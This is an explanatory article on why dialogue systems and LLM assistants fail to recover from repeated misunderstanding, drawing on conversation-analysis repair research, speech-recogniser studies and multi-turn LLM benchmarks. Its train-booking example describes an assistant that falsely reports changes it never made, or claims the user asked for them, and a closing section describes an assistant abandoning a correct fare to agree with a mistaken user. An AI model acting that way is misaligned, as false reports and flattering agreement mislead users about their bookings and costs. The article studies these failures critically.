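# How dialogue systems recover, or fail to recover, from repeated misunderstanding

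## What is repeated misunderstanding, and how do people deal with it?

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in speech or text. Examples include telephone menus that take spoken commands, voice programs such as Siri, and assistants, meaning dialogue systems that run on large language models (neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues). All of them sometimes fail to understand their users. Usually the user objects or rephrases, and the conversation moves on. Repeated misunderstanding occurs when the correction fails too. Engineers have worked on this problem since the early telephone systems. Since the 1970s, conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk to see how people organise it, have described how people handle the same problem with each other.

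### A train booking

A user has booked a train out on the 10th and a train home on the 15th, but now wants to travel home on the 13th. They type, "Move my train to the 13th, cheapest fare please." The assistant moves the outward journey to the 13th and confirms the change. The user replies, "No, I meant the return ticket." In British usage, a return ticket can also mean a ticket that covers both journeys, so the correction is ambiguous too, and the assistant books another outward train on the 13th.

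A misunderstanding could lead to a loop, in which the system repeats the same reply, question or failed action without making progress. For example, an assistant apologises and confirms an outward train on the 13th. The user types "the RETURN", and the assistant repeats the apology and confirms the same train.

The assistant may instead guess, acting on one of several interpretations without saying so. For example, it takes "return ticket" to mean the whole booking, moves both journeys to the 13th, and replies "Your booking is up to date." If it had happened to choose only the journey home, the guess would have been right and the user satisfied.

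At first, a confabulation would look better than either. The assistant might say that the journey home is now on the 13th at the lowest fare, when nothing about that journey has changed, or falsely explain that it moved the outward train because the user asked it to. Confabulation means stating invented content as fact, and in the broad sense it includes invented accounts of what the user said or what the system did. Bensen (2026), in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, uses the word more narrowly, for invented facts about the world, and gives separate names to false restatements of the conversation. In one of Bensen's own working sessions, the user had promised to reunify some code later. The assistant opened with "Got it" and then put that promise on a list of things to avoid. A reader might miss the error because the reply begins by signalling understanding, though one person's transcripts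 cannot show how common such errors are.

The remaining possibility is that the assistant admits its mistake and offers an alternative. It writes: "I have changed your outward journey twice, and that isn't what you wanted. Do you want to travel home on the 13th instead of the 15th? If so, I'll put the outward journey back to the 10th and look for the cheapest train home. You can also make the change yourself on the bookings page." Whichever way the user answers, this conversation has a good chance of ending in recovery, meaning that the user gets what they asked for, or a workable alternative, after a failure to understand.

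### Non-understanding and misunderstanding

A dialogue system can fail to understand a user either by getting no usable interpretation of what they said (a non-understanding) or by getting a wrong interpretation and acting on it (a misunderstanding). When a misunderstanding happens, there is usually no sign that anything is wrong.

The system can directly detect only a non-understanding, such as when a speech recogniser returns no words or the component that matches words to tasks finds no task that fits. A designer can write a rule for these cases. In a misunderstanding, every step finishes normally. The assistant in the example found a journey and a date, called the booking service and received a confirmation. Because the error depends on what the user wanted, the system has no evidence of it unless the user objects. Language models make detection harder because they can produce a fluent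 reply to almost any input, so a clear non-understanding seldom occurs.

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines four states that listeners may believe they are in. In state 0, the listener did not notice that the speaker said anything. In state 1, they noticed but did not hear the words correctly. In state 2, they heard the words correctly, and in state 3, they understood what the speaker meant. The two kinds of failure differ in which state the listener believes they have reached. A listener who believes they have reached only state 1 or 2 can ask for help, but one who wrongly believes they have reached state 3 has no reason to. Clark and Brennan give an example from the Marx Brothers, in which Groucho wants Chico to meet Mr. Jones and Chico asks where he should meet him. Chico has heard every word but misunderstood what Groucho meant by "meet".

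The states can also apply to parts of an utterance. In the example, the assistant understood "the 13th" and "cheapest fare" but got the train wrong.

Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, reviewed nine fields of research and judged misunderstandings most consequential when neither party notices them. Users of dialogue systems may be poorly placed to notice them. Abbaschian cites 2016 work by Corti and Gillespie in which people started repairs less often when they knew they were talking to an artificial agent. That work predates today's assistants, and habits may have changed, but a system that relies on users to point out misunderstandings may leave some uncorrected.

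### What counts as repeated

Repeated misunderstanding means two or more failures in a row on the same unmet request, continuing after the user has tried to correct the system. The failures can be of either kind or a mix of both, as when a system misreads the request and then can't interpret the correction. The train conversation qualifies from the assistant's second wrong booking onward.

Refusal and inability are different from misunderstanding. An assistant that declines to change a stranger's booking, or replies that it has no access to the booking service, has understood the request. *Grounding* (Kruijff-Korbayová, 2008), a set of lecture slides on Clark's later work, adds a state 4 to the ladder, in which the listener is considering whether to take up what the speaker has proposed. Refusal and inability belong at that level, where rewording the request will not help. Research on voice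 systems does not always separate them from failures to understand. *An analysis of dialogue repair in virtual assistants* (2024) draws on an earlier list of errors that puts "Sorry, I didn't understand" in the same category as messages that the system cannot perform the task. It makes sense for the user to rephrase after the first kind of message and to give up after the second.

Some cases are hard to classify from the transcript alone. Suppose the assistant had a tool for changing outward journeys but not return journeys, and used that tool each time. The conversation would look exactly like a repeated misunderstanding, but even a clear explanation from the user wouldn't end it.

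When users change their minds, they can look like they are correcting a misunderstanding. If the assistant correctly moves the journey home to the 13th and the user writes "No, make it the 14th", the assistant had understood the original request. Counting failures by searching for words like "no" will therefore give too high a total.

### How people repair a conversation

Conversation analysts use the word repair for the steps by which people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. The word, phrase or assumption that caused the trouble is called the trouble source. Someone initiates the repair by signalling trouble, and someone completes it by supplying the fix. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, chose "repair" over "correction" because much of what they saw involved no mistake, as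 when a speaker searches for a name. They also concluded that anything a person says can become a trouble source.

Their central step was to separate who initiates a repair from who completes it, which gives four types.

| Who initiates | Who completes | A case from Schegloff and colleagues | An equivalent in the train booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | A speaker says "this year" and changes it to "this quarter" | The user types "the 12th, sorry, the 13th" |
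| Listener | Speaker | Told that Al is here today, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan changes it to "Well, he was" | The assistant asks "Which journey?" and the user replies "The one home" |
| Speaker | Listener | A speaker cannot recall Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan" | The user cannot remember what the cheap fare is called, and the assistant names it |
| Listener | Listener | One person says "playing around", and the other changes it to "fooling around" | The user writes "my outward train home" and the assistant answers "your return train" |

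Some of these types are much more common than others. People mostly repair their own talk, which Schegloff and colleagues attributed to the order in which speakers and listeners get chances to make repairs. Speakers get the first chance, during their own turn and just after it. Listeners tend to wait until the turn is over, and often a moment longer, which gives the speaker another chance. When listeners do step in, they usually point out the problem and let the speaker fix it. Schegloff and colleagues based this argument on case-by-case analysis of transcripts of recorded conversations. The "preference" in the paper's title refers to a pattern in the order of turns, not to what people privately want.

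A repair can also fail. In one transcript, Roger asks what the others think, Ken answers "Hm?" after a two-second silence, and Roger tells him to forget it. Most repairs succeed, and most are over quickly.

Analysts number the positions where repair can start. First position is the turn containing the trouble source, the words that cause the problem. Second position is the reply, where a listener who has noticed a problem can ask "Who?" or "Sorry?". A listener who has misunderstood without noticing answers as usual. The answer reveals the misunderstanding to the original speaker, who can then correct it in third position, for example by saying "No, I meant the return ticket."

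Schegloff (1992) describes the parts of such corrections in *Repair after Next Turn*. In one example, a press officer at a Civil Defense headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. The engineer starts to point out the shelters, but she tells him that she means the roads. He says "Oh!" and answers again. A full correction starts with a "no", rejects the wrong reading ("I don't mean the shelters") and then gives the right one ("I mean the roads"). Speakers often leave a part out. The train user left out the rejection. Saying "I don't mean the journey out, I mean the journey home" would probably have prevented the second wrong booking.

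In Schegloff's account, people who correct a misunderstanding rarely just repeat the same words more clearly. Much more often, they contrast what they meant with the wrong reading, reword the message, add specifics or explain. The correction also gives the listener another chance to respond to the original request. In the train booking, the 13th and the cheapest fare therefore still stand after the user's "No", even though the user hasn't mentioned either again. How assistants respond to corrections has to be tested by experiment.

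Listeners occasionally notice their own misunderstanding a turn later, in fourth position. In one case, a civil defense director telephones the manager of a truck yard and asks for Phil. The manager's son, also called Phil, answers, and the director begins to talk about trucks until the son says, "Oh you want my daddy." Schegloff had only a handful of such cases, because people repair nearly all misunderstandings earlier. He found no regular place for repairing a misunderstanding after fourth position. In *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space*, Ekberg examined a case that was not repaired in any of these positions, and described it as rare.

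People also let misunderstandings pass. Schegloff gives the example of two sisters on the telephone. Betty asks whether Ann's husband, Bud, had missed his golf, and Ann, who thinks the question is about herself, complains that she is not allowed to go boating. Betty sympathises, then asks about Bud again as though for the first time, without ever saying "No, I meant Bud." A system that learned of its errors only through explicit corrections would have missed this one. Schegloff also notes that a speaker who lets a misreading go may seem to have endorsed it. Repairs may stay open more often in writing than in speech. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* concerns discussions in which nobody has to answer, and its full title describes repairs there as "widely initiated but often uncompleted".

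### How often people ask, and how specifically

Most of this early work concerned English. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, tested whether its findings held in other languages. They filmed informal conversation among families and friends in twelve languages from eight language families, including Lao, Siwu, Russian and Argentine Sign Language, and coded every repair that a listener initiated. In 48.5 hours of recordings, they found 2,053 cases, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Asking for help with understanding is a routine part of conversation, though designers often treat it as an embarrassment.

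In every language, the listeners' requests fell mainly into three types, which together made up 92 percent of cases on average. In an open request, such as "Huh?", the listener signals only that there is a problem. In a restricted request, such as "Who?", the listener identifies the part that needs fixing. In a restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", the listener proposes an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. For the train booking, the three types would be "Sorry?", "Which journey?" and "The journey home, on the 15th?"

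Dingemanse and colleagues found that people asking for clarification make the most specific request they can. In their statistical model, the chance of an open request, such as "Huh?", was 39 percent in ordinary conditions and 76 to 78 percent when noise or overlapping talk had masked the words, or when the listener was busy with something else.

When an open request failed and the listener had to try again, the chance of another open request fell to about 17 percent. Schegloff and colleagues had seen the same shift toward more specific requests in English. In one of their transcripts, a speaker mentions a cousin who "teaches there". The listener asks where, and the speaker answers "Columbia". The listener tries "Columbia?" and then "You mean Manhattan?" The last guess is wrong, but it helps because it shows the speaker what the listener has in mind. The speaker explains that Columbia is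 a big university and wonders whether it is in a place called Columbia, and the listener then understands which Columbia is meant.

Specific requests take more effort from the listener and less from the speaker. "Huh?" is short, but the speaker then has to say everything again, whereas an offer like "She had a boy?" needs only a "yeah". Dingemanse and colleagues found that a request and its answer together were on average about as long as the single turn they repaired. If length is a fair measure of effort, people fix trouble with little effort.

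The study recorded which questions listeners chose to ask. It did not assign them to ask vague or specific ones and compare the results, so it cannot show that specificity makes repairs succeed. Friends also share years of context that a booking system lacks.

### Understanding well enough

Clark and Brennan argue that people try to reach the mutual belief that the listener has understood the speaker "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". They call this process grounding. On this view, a contribution to a conversation is complete only when the speaker has presented an utterance and the listener has given evidence of understanding it.

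Silence is weak evidence that a listener has understood. Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive signs: an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", continued attention, or a next turn that fits. The fitting next turn is usually the most informative, because its content shows how the listener took the previous one. The assistant's first reply, though flawed, named the outward journey, so the user could see the mistake at once. "Your booking is up to date" would have hidden it, perhaps until the user reached the platform.

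People need stronger evidence that they have been understood when a mistake would matter more. Callers to British directory enquiries read the telephone number back more than 70 percent of the time, since a number that is nearly right is useless. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan gives the example of a man who hates being stood up in public and so needs strong evidence that his friend has understood the arrangement. By the same reasoning, a dialogue system should explicitly confirm a travel date but hardly needs to confirm a request for a restaurant idea.

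The theory also includes Clark and Brennan's principle of least collaborative effort, which is that people try to minimise their combined work from the start of a contribution until both accept it. This explains why speakers often say something rough and let the listener help. "Move my train to the 13th" is a sensible opening if one short question can settle which train, but it creates more work if the listener never asks.

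The effort needed to clear up a misunderstanding depends on the medium. Typing takes more effort than speaking, but a typed message stays on the screen for both parties to consult. In a chat with an assistant, nearly all the effort of a failed attempt falls on the user, because the program can produce a paragraph in a second or two and the user has to read it, find the error and type a reply.

### A working standard for good recovery

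This research suggests that a system that has failed to understand should identify what it didn't understand, ask the most specific question it can, not ask the same thing twice, and stop when another attempt is no longer worth the effort. For now this is a hypothesis, because the research studied people talking to people, and systems might do better with other methods.

Locating the trouble means keeping what the system has understood correctly and asking only about the rest. In the train booking, the date and fare are settled, but the journey is not. People do this more easily than programs, because a system may assign its highest confidence to the part it got wrong.

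The advice to be specific follows from the twelve-language study and from least collaborative effort. A user can answer "Do you want to travel home on the 13th instead of the 15th?" in one word, whereas after "Please rephrase your request" they have to write the message again and guess what was wrong with it. However, a tired user may say yes to a proposal that is only nearly right, and a string of wrong proposals could be more irritating than a single "I didn't follow that." In one of the few direct tests, Gabriel Skantze had human operators work from a speech recogniser's faulty output.

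The idea of not asking the same thing twice comes from how people change their requests after a failure. One reason is that a question that did not get the missing detail the first time will probably get the same answer from the same user again. But asking again is reasonable if noise, such as a passing lorry, drowned out the reply.

The stopping rule extends the idea of least effort to cases where attempts keep failing. Let *p* be the chance that another attempt succeeds, *B* the benefit of success over the best available alternative, and *C* the time and effort the attempt takes from both parties. Another attempt is worth making while *p* × *B* is greater than *C*. Suppose that changing the train on the bookings page would take the user three minutes, and another round with the assistant takes thirty seconds. If success saves the whole three minutes, another attempt is worth making only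 when its chance of success is better than one in six. The threshold is higher when a failed attempt can do damage, as it can in this conversation, where each wrong booking may carry a fee. A system rarely knows *p* accurately, but repeated failures on the same request are a reason to lower the estimate.

Each part of the standard could be wrong for machines. If users recover as often after a vague request to rephrase as after a specific question, such as the one about the journey home, then specificity matters less than the evidence from human conversation suggests. If repeating a question works as well as changing it, the rule about changing it should also be dropped.

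## Why does one misunderstanding make the next more likely?

A second failure often follows a first because the cause of the first is still there. A caller with a bad line still has a bad line on the next try. Suppose one caller in five has a poor connection, and a system misunderstands those callers 60 percent of the time and everyone else 10 percent of the time. Overall, 20 percent of first requests fail. But most of those failures happen to callers with poor connections, so the next attempt after a failure goes wrong 40 percent of the time, even if nobody has changed how they speak.

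Failures can also cause further failures. After a misunderstanding, users change how they talk, sometimes in ways the system handles badly, and an assistant's wrong reply stays in the conversation and can affect later replies. Studies of telephone systems focused on the user's speech, while studies of assistants focus on the model. Both have to separate these effects from failures caused by requests that were hard all along.

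### How people speak after an error

*Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, 2006) analyses 152 conversations between 39 students and TOOT, an experimental telephone system for train information. Of the students' 2,328 turns, 672 were attempts to correct an earlier failure. Two of the researchers listened for over-articulation, speaking more slowly and loudly than usual, with exaggerated pitch and extra pauses. They heard it in 52 percent of corrections and 12 percent of other turns. Earlier studies by Oviatt and by Levow had found similar changes.

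Over-articulating helps a person who missed a word, but speech recognisers of the time were trained mostly on ordinary speech. TOOT misrecognised 70 percent of the over-articulated corrections, but it also misrecognised 52 percent of the others, so over-articulation can't be the whole explanation.

The wording of corrections was probably part of the reason. At many points in the call, TOOT could match only the answers its designers expected, and they had written no rules for corrections. If TOOT asked for a city and the caller began by correcting the departure time, the recogniser could not match the sentence. The results for different kinds of correction fit this explanation. The examples below all correct the sentence "I want to go to Boston on Sunday."

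| What the caller did | Example | Share of corrections | Word error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the request | "I want to go to Boston on Sunday" | 39% | 45% |
| Left something out | "I want to go to Boston" | 32% | 52% |
| Reworded it | "To Boston on Sunday" | 19% | 72% |
| Added something | "To Boston on Sunday at 8 p.m." | 8% | 90% |

Schegloff found that people correcting each other usually reword and add detail. Callers who did the same with TOOT got the worst results. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of correction, because callers chose how to correct the system and may have reworded the more difficult requests. Their choice also depended on what TOOT had just done. When it said it could not understand and asked them to repeat, 59 percent of corrections were plain repeats. When it had got something wrong, the most common correction was to leave something out.

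Some corrections are hard to recognise as corrections. Danieli's *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* (1996) describes an Italian railway phone line whose recogniser sometimes returned "Arona" when callers said "Roma". When the system asked one caller, "Do you want to travel from Milano to Arona?", the caller answered, "From Milano to Roma." Danieli reports that Italian callers very often corrected the system this way, repeating themselves more loudly without saying "no", but gives no count. Repetition in Italian mostly signals agreement, although speakers use a flatter intonation when they agree. A program that looked only for a "no" would miss the correction, and one that treated repetition as agreement would book a trip to the wrong town.

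In *Corrections in spoken dialogue systems*, an earlier paper on the same TOOT calls, Swerts, Litman and Hirschberg (2000) found that TOOT misrecognised corrections more often than other turns but was no more likely to reject them. The extra failures were therefore mostly misunderstandings, in which TOOT carried on with the wrong words instead of asking again. The caller then had a new error to correct.

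### Does each attempt go worse than the last?

In the TOOT calls, the system at first misunderstood more of each successive correction. Litman and colleagues measured how much of the travel information in each correction, such as the cities and times, the system got wrong. The average was 43 percent for the first correction of an error, 57 percent for the second and 63 percent for the third. The later averages vary erratically because few callers made that many corrections. There were 311 first corrections, 84 third ones and only 15 sixth ones.

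It is unclear whether callers made recognition worse by exaggerating their speech more with each attempt. Their speech became slower and higher in pitch, but it also became quieter, and listeners did not hear significantly more over-articulation. The correlation between the number of attempts and recognition was also weak, at −0.15. Callers usually reach a third correction only after two have failed, so third attempts include a larger share of difficult names, voices and phone lines. Some of the rise in errors would therefore have appeared even if failure had no effect on anyone's speech.

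In *Speech and Speech Recognition during Dictation Corrections*, Vertanen (2006) had twenty-four people dictate sentences to a program that only simulated speech recognition. Vertanen had decided in advance which sentences would "fail", so everyone had to repeat the same ones, however clearly they spoke. Over-articulation was rated from 0 to 2. On the sentences people later repeated in full, it averaged 0.17 when they were simply reading aloud, 0.73 when they believed the computer was listening but it had not yet made an error on that sentence, and 0.99 after the first error. They also slowed from 4.3 syllables a second to about 3.6.

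Vertanen then ran the recordings through three real recognisers. Error rates on the repeated sentences stayed about the same or fell. Repeating only a word or phrase caused more trouble, because the recogniser no longer had the surrounding words to help it choose between similar sounds. One research system did much worse on these fragments, while a commercial dictation program did only slightly worse.

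The speakers read sentences aloud in a quiet room, which is much easier than calling a train line. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that over-articulation alone caused the rising errors in the TOOT calls. Difficult requests and unexpected wording probably caused many of them.

### Do current speech recognisers still have this problem?

Speech recognisers have improved a great deal. Their errors are usually measured by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct text. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026), the best systems had error rates of 20 to 30 percent in 2005, while the best now have rates of about 2 percent on speech read aloud and 5 to 12 percent on spontaneous speech.

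Shouting still makes speech harder for machines to recognise. In *BERSting at the Screams*, Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) had 98 actors speak and shout phrases such as "zebra cats walking on lamps" into their phones. Whisper turbo, a recogniser from OpenAI, had a word error rate of 23.3 percent when they didn't shout and 37.4 percent when they did. Both rates would be lower for a train booking, since a recogniser can't use context to predict the next word of a nonsense phrase. But the actors said the same phrases both ways, so the difference comes from how they said them.

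Careful pronunciation now seems to help. *Phonological complexity, speech style, and individual differences influence ASR performance for Tarifit* reports that an Arabic speech recogniser transcribed Tarifit, a language of northern Morocco, more accurately when people spoke clearly than when they spoke casually. The same may not be true when someone stretches out every syllable after being misunderstood three times.

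A user flustered by one misunderstanding may also stumble over their words, and speech recognisers often get those words wrong. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), recognisers got only 30 to 56 percent of broken-off and repeated words right, although the speakers who stumbled most did not always have the most recognition errors overall.

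A low average error rate is a poor guide to how a recogniser will handle an unusual voice. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven systems in October and November 2026. Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had error rates of 7.4 and 7.3 percent on quiet speech, but 34.7 and 8.8 percent when the speaker whispered. That comparison used one speaker, but a check on recordings of 107 people also found large differences between systems. Few people whisper at a machine that has misunderstood them, so the result is only a reason not to rely on averages.

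None of the speakers in these recordings were correcting a real error. The best guess from the recordings is that raising your voice can still make the next failure more likely, but speaking carefully usually doesn't.

People still adapt to machines. In a controlled experiment, *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* found that both age groups used longer and higher-pitched utterances with a smart speaker than with a person. *Differences in Interactions with a Conversational Agent* describes a user who asked Clova, a Korean voice assistant, for songs by "Miss Lee Mi Ja". Clova treated "Miss" as part of the singer's name and found nothing. The user eventually worked out that "Miss" was the problem and left it out. Tactics like this worked, but the users disliked having to learn them.

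### A request in five pieces

Typing removes the problem of the voice, but failures still follow one another in text. The best-known evidence comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025), which took requests that language models could usually handle in a single message, split them into pieces and revealed them one per turn.

One example is a school maths problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

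In the split version, the user starts by asking how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other pieces are that the fight is with his sister, he can make 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60 in total, and 2 melt every 15 minutes.

Suppose the pieces arrive in that order. After the fourth, the problem looks complete and the answer appears to be three hours. When the fifth arrives, the assistant has to start the calculation again. If it adjusts the old answer instead, it might reason that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and take another 1.2 hours to replace, for a total of 4.2 hours. This plausible answer is wrong because snowballs also melt during the extra time.

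Laban and Hayashi prepared 600 requests across six tasks: writing code, querying databases, issuing commands to other software, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. They tested 15 models, running each request ten times in each of three formats, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece of a split request per turn. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. The assistant could therefore make several attempts at a split request but only one at a complete request.

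Despite the extra attempts, every model did worse on every task when the request came in pieces, with an average drop of 39 percent. GPT-4.1, a leading model when the study appeared in May 2025, fell from 92 to 71 percent on the maths problems and from 93 to 46 percent on the database queries. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before they answer, lost about as much as the others.

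When the user sent all the pieces together as a bulleted list, the models kept 95.1 percent of their original performance, so little of the drop came from information lost in splitting the request. In a further test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became less reliable with as few as two pieces.

More turns alone did not cause the problem. The same two models translated a German document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when it arrived whole. Each new pair of sentences only adds to the translation, whereas the detail that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

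Unlike a real user, the simulated user keeps supplying new facts but never says, "No, that's wrong." The experiment therefore shows how assistants cope with information that should change an earlier answer, but not how they respond to an explicit correction. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations would go worse, because real users can wander off the subject or leave out something essential. But real users can also object when they see a mistake, which might help.

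### Less able, or less reliable?

The average drop could mean that the models became worse at the tasks or that their results varied more from one run to the next. Laban and Hayashi measured the two separately. Aptitude is how well a model scores in its best runs, taken as the 90th percentile across the ten runs of a request. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

Suppose a model solves the snowball problem in all ten runs when it gets the problem all at once, but in only six when it gets it in pieces. Its aptitude is 100 in both cases because it can solve the problem, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100 and its average score falls from 100 to 60.

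Most of the drop was in reliability. Aptitude fell by 16 percent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. When a request was given in pieces, the best and worst runs were typically about 50 points apart. Aptitude is a generous measure, because on tasks marked only right or wrong, two successes in ten are enough for a full score under the usual way of calculating percentiles. A small loss of aptitude therefore means only that the model can still sometimes succeed, and a user who asks once may well get a wrong answer.

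Each request was tested in both formats, so the difficulty of the requests can't explain the difference. The snowball problem, for example, is equally hard in both. The variation between runs suggests that small differences early in a conversation can have large effects later.

Laban and Hayashi tested the effect of randomness by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. When GPT-4o received complete requests, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut its unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. When it received requests in pieces, its unreliability was still about 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0. A language model can give different replies to the same input even at temperature 0, and one different word in an early reply can lead to a different conversation.

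### What goes wrong in the replies

Laban and Hayashi suggest four causes in their introduction: the models write long replies, offer complete solutions too early, make wrong assumptions about missing details, and rely too much on their earlier wrong answers.

The causes reinforce one another. If a user asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, an assistant can give a full answer only by inventing the number of snowballs and the speed at which he makes them. A longer reply can contain more invented details. When the user later supplies the real numbers, the invented ones are still in the conversation, and the model may mix them up. The reasoning models' replies were on average a third longer than those of the other models, which may be one reason the extra reasoning did not help.

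A later list in the paper combines the early solutions with the wrong assumptions and adds that models pay too much attention to the first and last turns and neglect the middle ones. In the snowball problem, such a model would use the question and the melting but overlook the target of 60. These are possible explanations for the drop, and the paper's main results do not show how much each contributes.

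### Is the problem what users leave unsaid?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance drops but disagree about why. They argue that the models can still do the tasks but fail because they misjudge what the user wants. In their view, guessing at missing details is reasonable for a model whose training rewards helpful answers and discourages evasive ones.

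They split success into two parts, working out the user's intent and carrying it out:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

An assistant's overall chance of success is a sum over everything the user might mean. Suppose an assistant picks the right journey to change only 60 percent of the time and, when it does, makes the right booking 95 percent of the time. If picking the wrong journey always leads to a wrong booking, the assistant succeeds in 57 percent of cases. Even if it made the right booking every time it picked the right journey, it would succeed in only 60 percent.

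Liu and colleagues conclude from this that larger models and better training cannot solve the problem on their own. When a user leaves something out, the information isn't in the conversation, so the model defaults to what an average user would mean. A larger model would only get better at predicting what an average user would mean.

This describes the first message in the train booking well. "Move my train to the 13th" could refer to either of the two trains, and no model, however large, can tell which from those words alone. A better model could still detect that there are two trains and ask which one the user means.

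The argument works less well for the results it is meant to explain. By the end of a split conversation, the user has normally supplied all the information, and most models do nearly as well as usual when they get the same pieces in a single message. The model fails to use the information properly when it arrives over several turns, and better training could plausibly improve that.

Liu and colleagues' own results suggest the same thing. They tested three models on four of the original tasks, with the pieces in a more natural order. On coding, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 98.3 to 78.4 percent, while GPT-5.2 fell from 83.2 to 39.4. Since DeepSeek could solve 78 percent of the problems from the pieces, missing information can't explain why GPT-5.2 scored so much lower.

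They also support their claim with a figure that appears to be a mistake. They reanalyse Laban and Hayashi's results and write that the relative loss stays at about 60 percent whatever the size of the model, but their own introduction gives a loss of about 30 percent. The 60 percent seems to be the share of performance that the models kept. The last column of Laban and Hayashi's main table is captioned as showing "drops", but it gives the share kept, which averages 61 percent. The loss is therefore 39 percent, as the original paper says. The 30 percent probably comes from two other figures in that paper, a fall from 90 to 65, which is a loss of 28 percent.

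The loss also varies between models. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, lost 38 percent, while GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, both from December 2025, lost about 47 and 36 percent. In the earlier study, models kept between 50.5 percent (OLMo-2-13B) and 66.1 percent (Llama 4 Scout). Claude 3 Haiku kept 52.4 percent and the newer, more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 65.9 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

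The models in these comparisons differ in age and training method as well as size, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of size. They do show that, up to the end of 2025, more capable models had not reliably avoided the problem, though this doesn't rule out that future models could.

Liu and colleagues argue more convincingly that when a user adds the next fact without objecting, a model often takes this as approval of its last answer. Schegloff noted that people can also take a missing objection as approval. One rule that Liu and colleagues' system extracted from failed conversations was that a user who has not explicitly approved a solution is not satisfied with it.

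To test whether the models were simply forgetting, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a memory tool that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation. Its average score rose only from 53.6 to 56.5 percent. When a second model instead rewrote the conversation as one clear request, the score rose to 73.9 percent. The models seem to have more trouble combining what the user has said into one request than remembering it.

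### Do an assistant's own replies mislead it?

A language model normally generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has said that Jay needs three hours, that statement is part of the text it uses to generate the next reply.

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, explain how a single error can spoil everything after it. They treat the assistant's understanding as a list of conditions it has inferred from the conversation. In their example, a user looking for a flight says, "Not before 6 p.m.," and the assistant records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m.

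When a user searches for a flight, each condition removes some options, and later conditions can't bring them back. If the assistant gets the time wrong, it removes the flight the user wants. Every flight it suggests will then be wrong, even if it understood the destination, price and airline correctly. When the user turns one down, the rejection doesn't show which condition is wrong. The assistant might drop the correct airline and keep the wrong time, and then it has two errors.

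A real assistant usually has the user's original words as well as its own interpretation, so it can go back to "Not before 6 p.m." and read it correctly. How often it does so has to be tested experimentally.

One of Laban and Hayashi's additional tests gives a partial answer. After the user had revealed all the pieces of the request, a final message repeated them together. The model then had the complete request in one message, as it did when the user sent all the pieces at once, but its input still included the earlier conversation.

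| Average over four tasks | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| Pieces over several turns | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Pieces over several turns, then all repeated | 66.5% | 76.6% |

Repeating the request recovered only about half of the loss. The rest must come from something in the earlier conversation, probably the model's own wrong answers. But the test can't separate their effect from that of the user's scattered messages, which were also in the conversation.

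A cleaner test would delete the assistant's replies and keep the user's messages. Morosini and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing past replies could leave the quality of later ones intact, and other work in which changing selected turns sometimes improved it. The first result shows that assistants can often manage without their old replies, but not that those replies were harmful, since removing harmful replies would have improved quality. Deleting replies can also make a user's message meaningless, as when the assistant has offered three trains and the user writes "the second one".

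The way users correct mistakes may make an assistant more dependent on its old replies. TOOT's callers often left something out when they corrected it, and the user in the train booking types only "the RETURN", without a date, fare or instruction. The assistant has to find these earlier in the conversation, where it has also twice confirmed an outward train on the 13th.

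## Why do assistants repeat a mistake, or drop a correct answer, when corrected?

In the train booking, the assistant repeats its mistake after the user corrects it. Assistants can also abandon a correct answer when a user questions it. Suppose the assistant has correctly quoted a fare of £42, and the user, thinking of an old advert, asks, "Shouldn't that be £36?" If the assistant apologises and agrees, the user will expect to pay £36 but be charged £42.

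Training a model to accept corrections more readily can reduce repeated mistakes, but it may also make the model drop correct answers when users wrongly dispute them. To find out how well a model handles corrections, researchers therefore have to challenge its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

### "Are you sure?"

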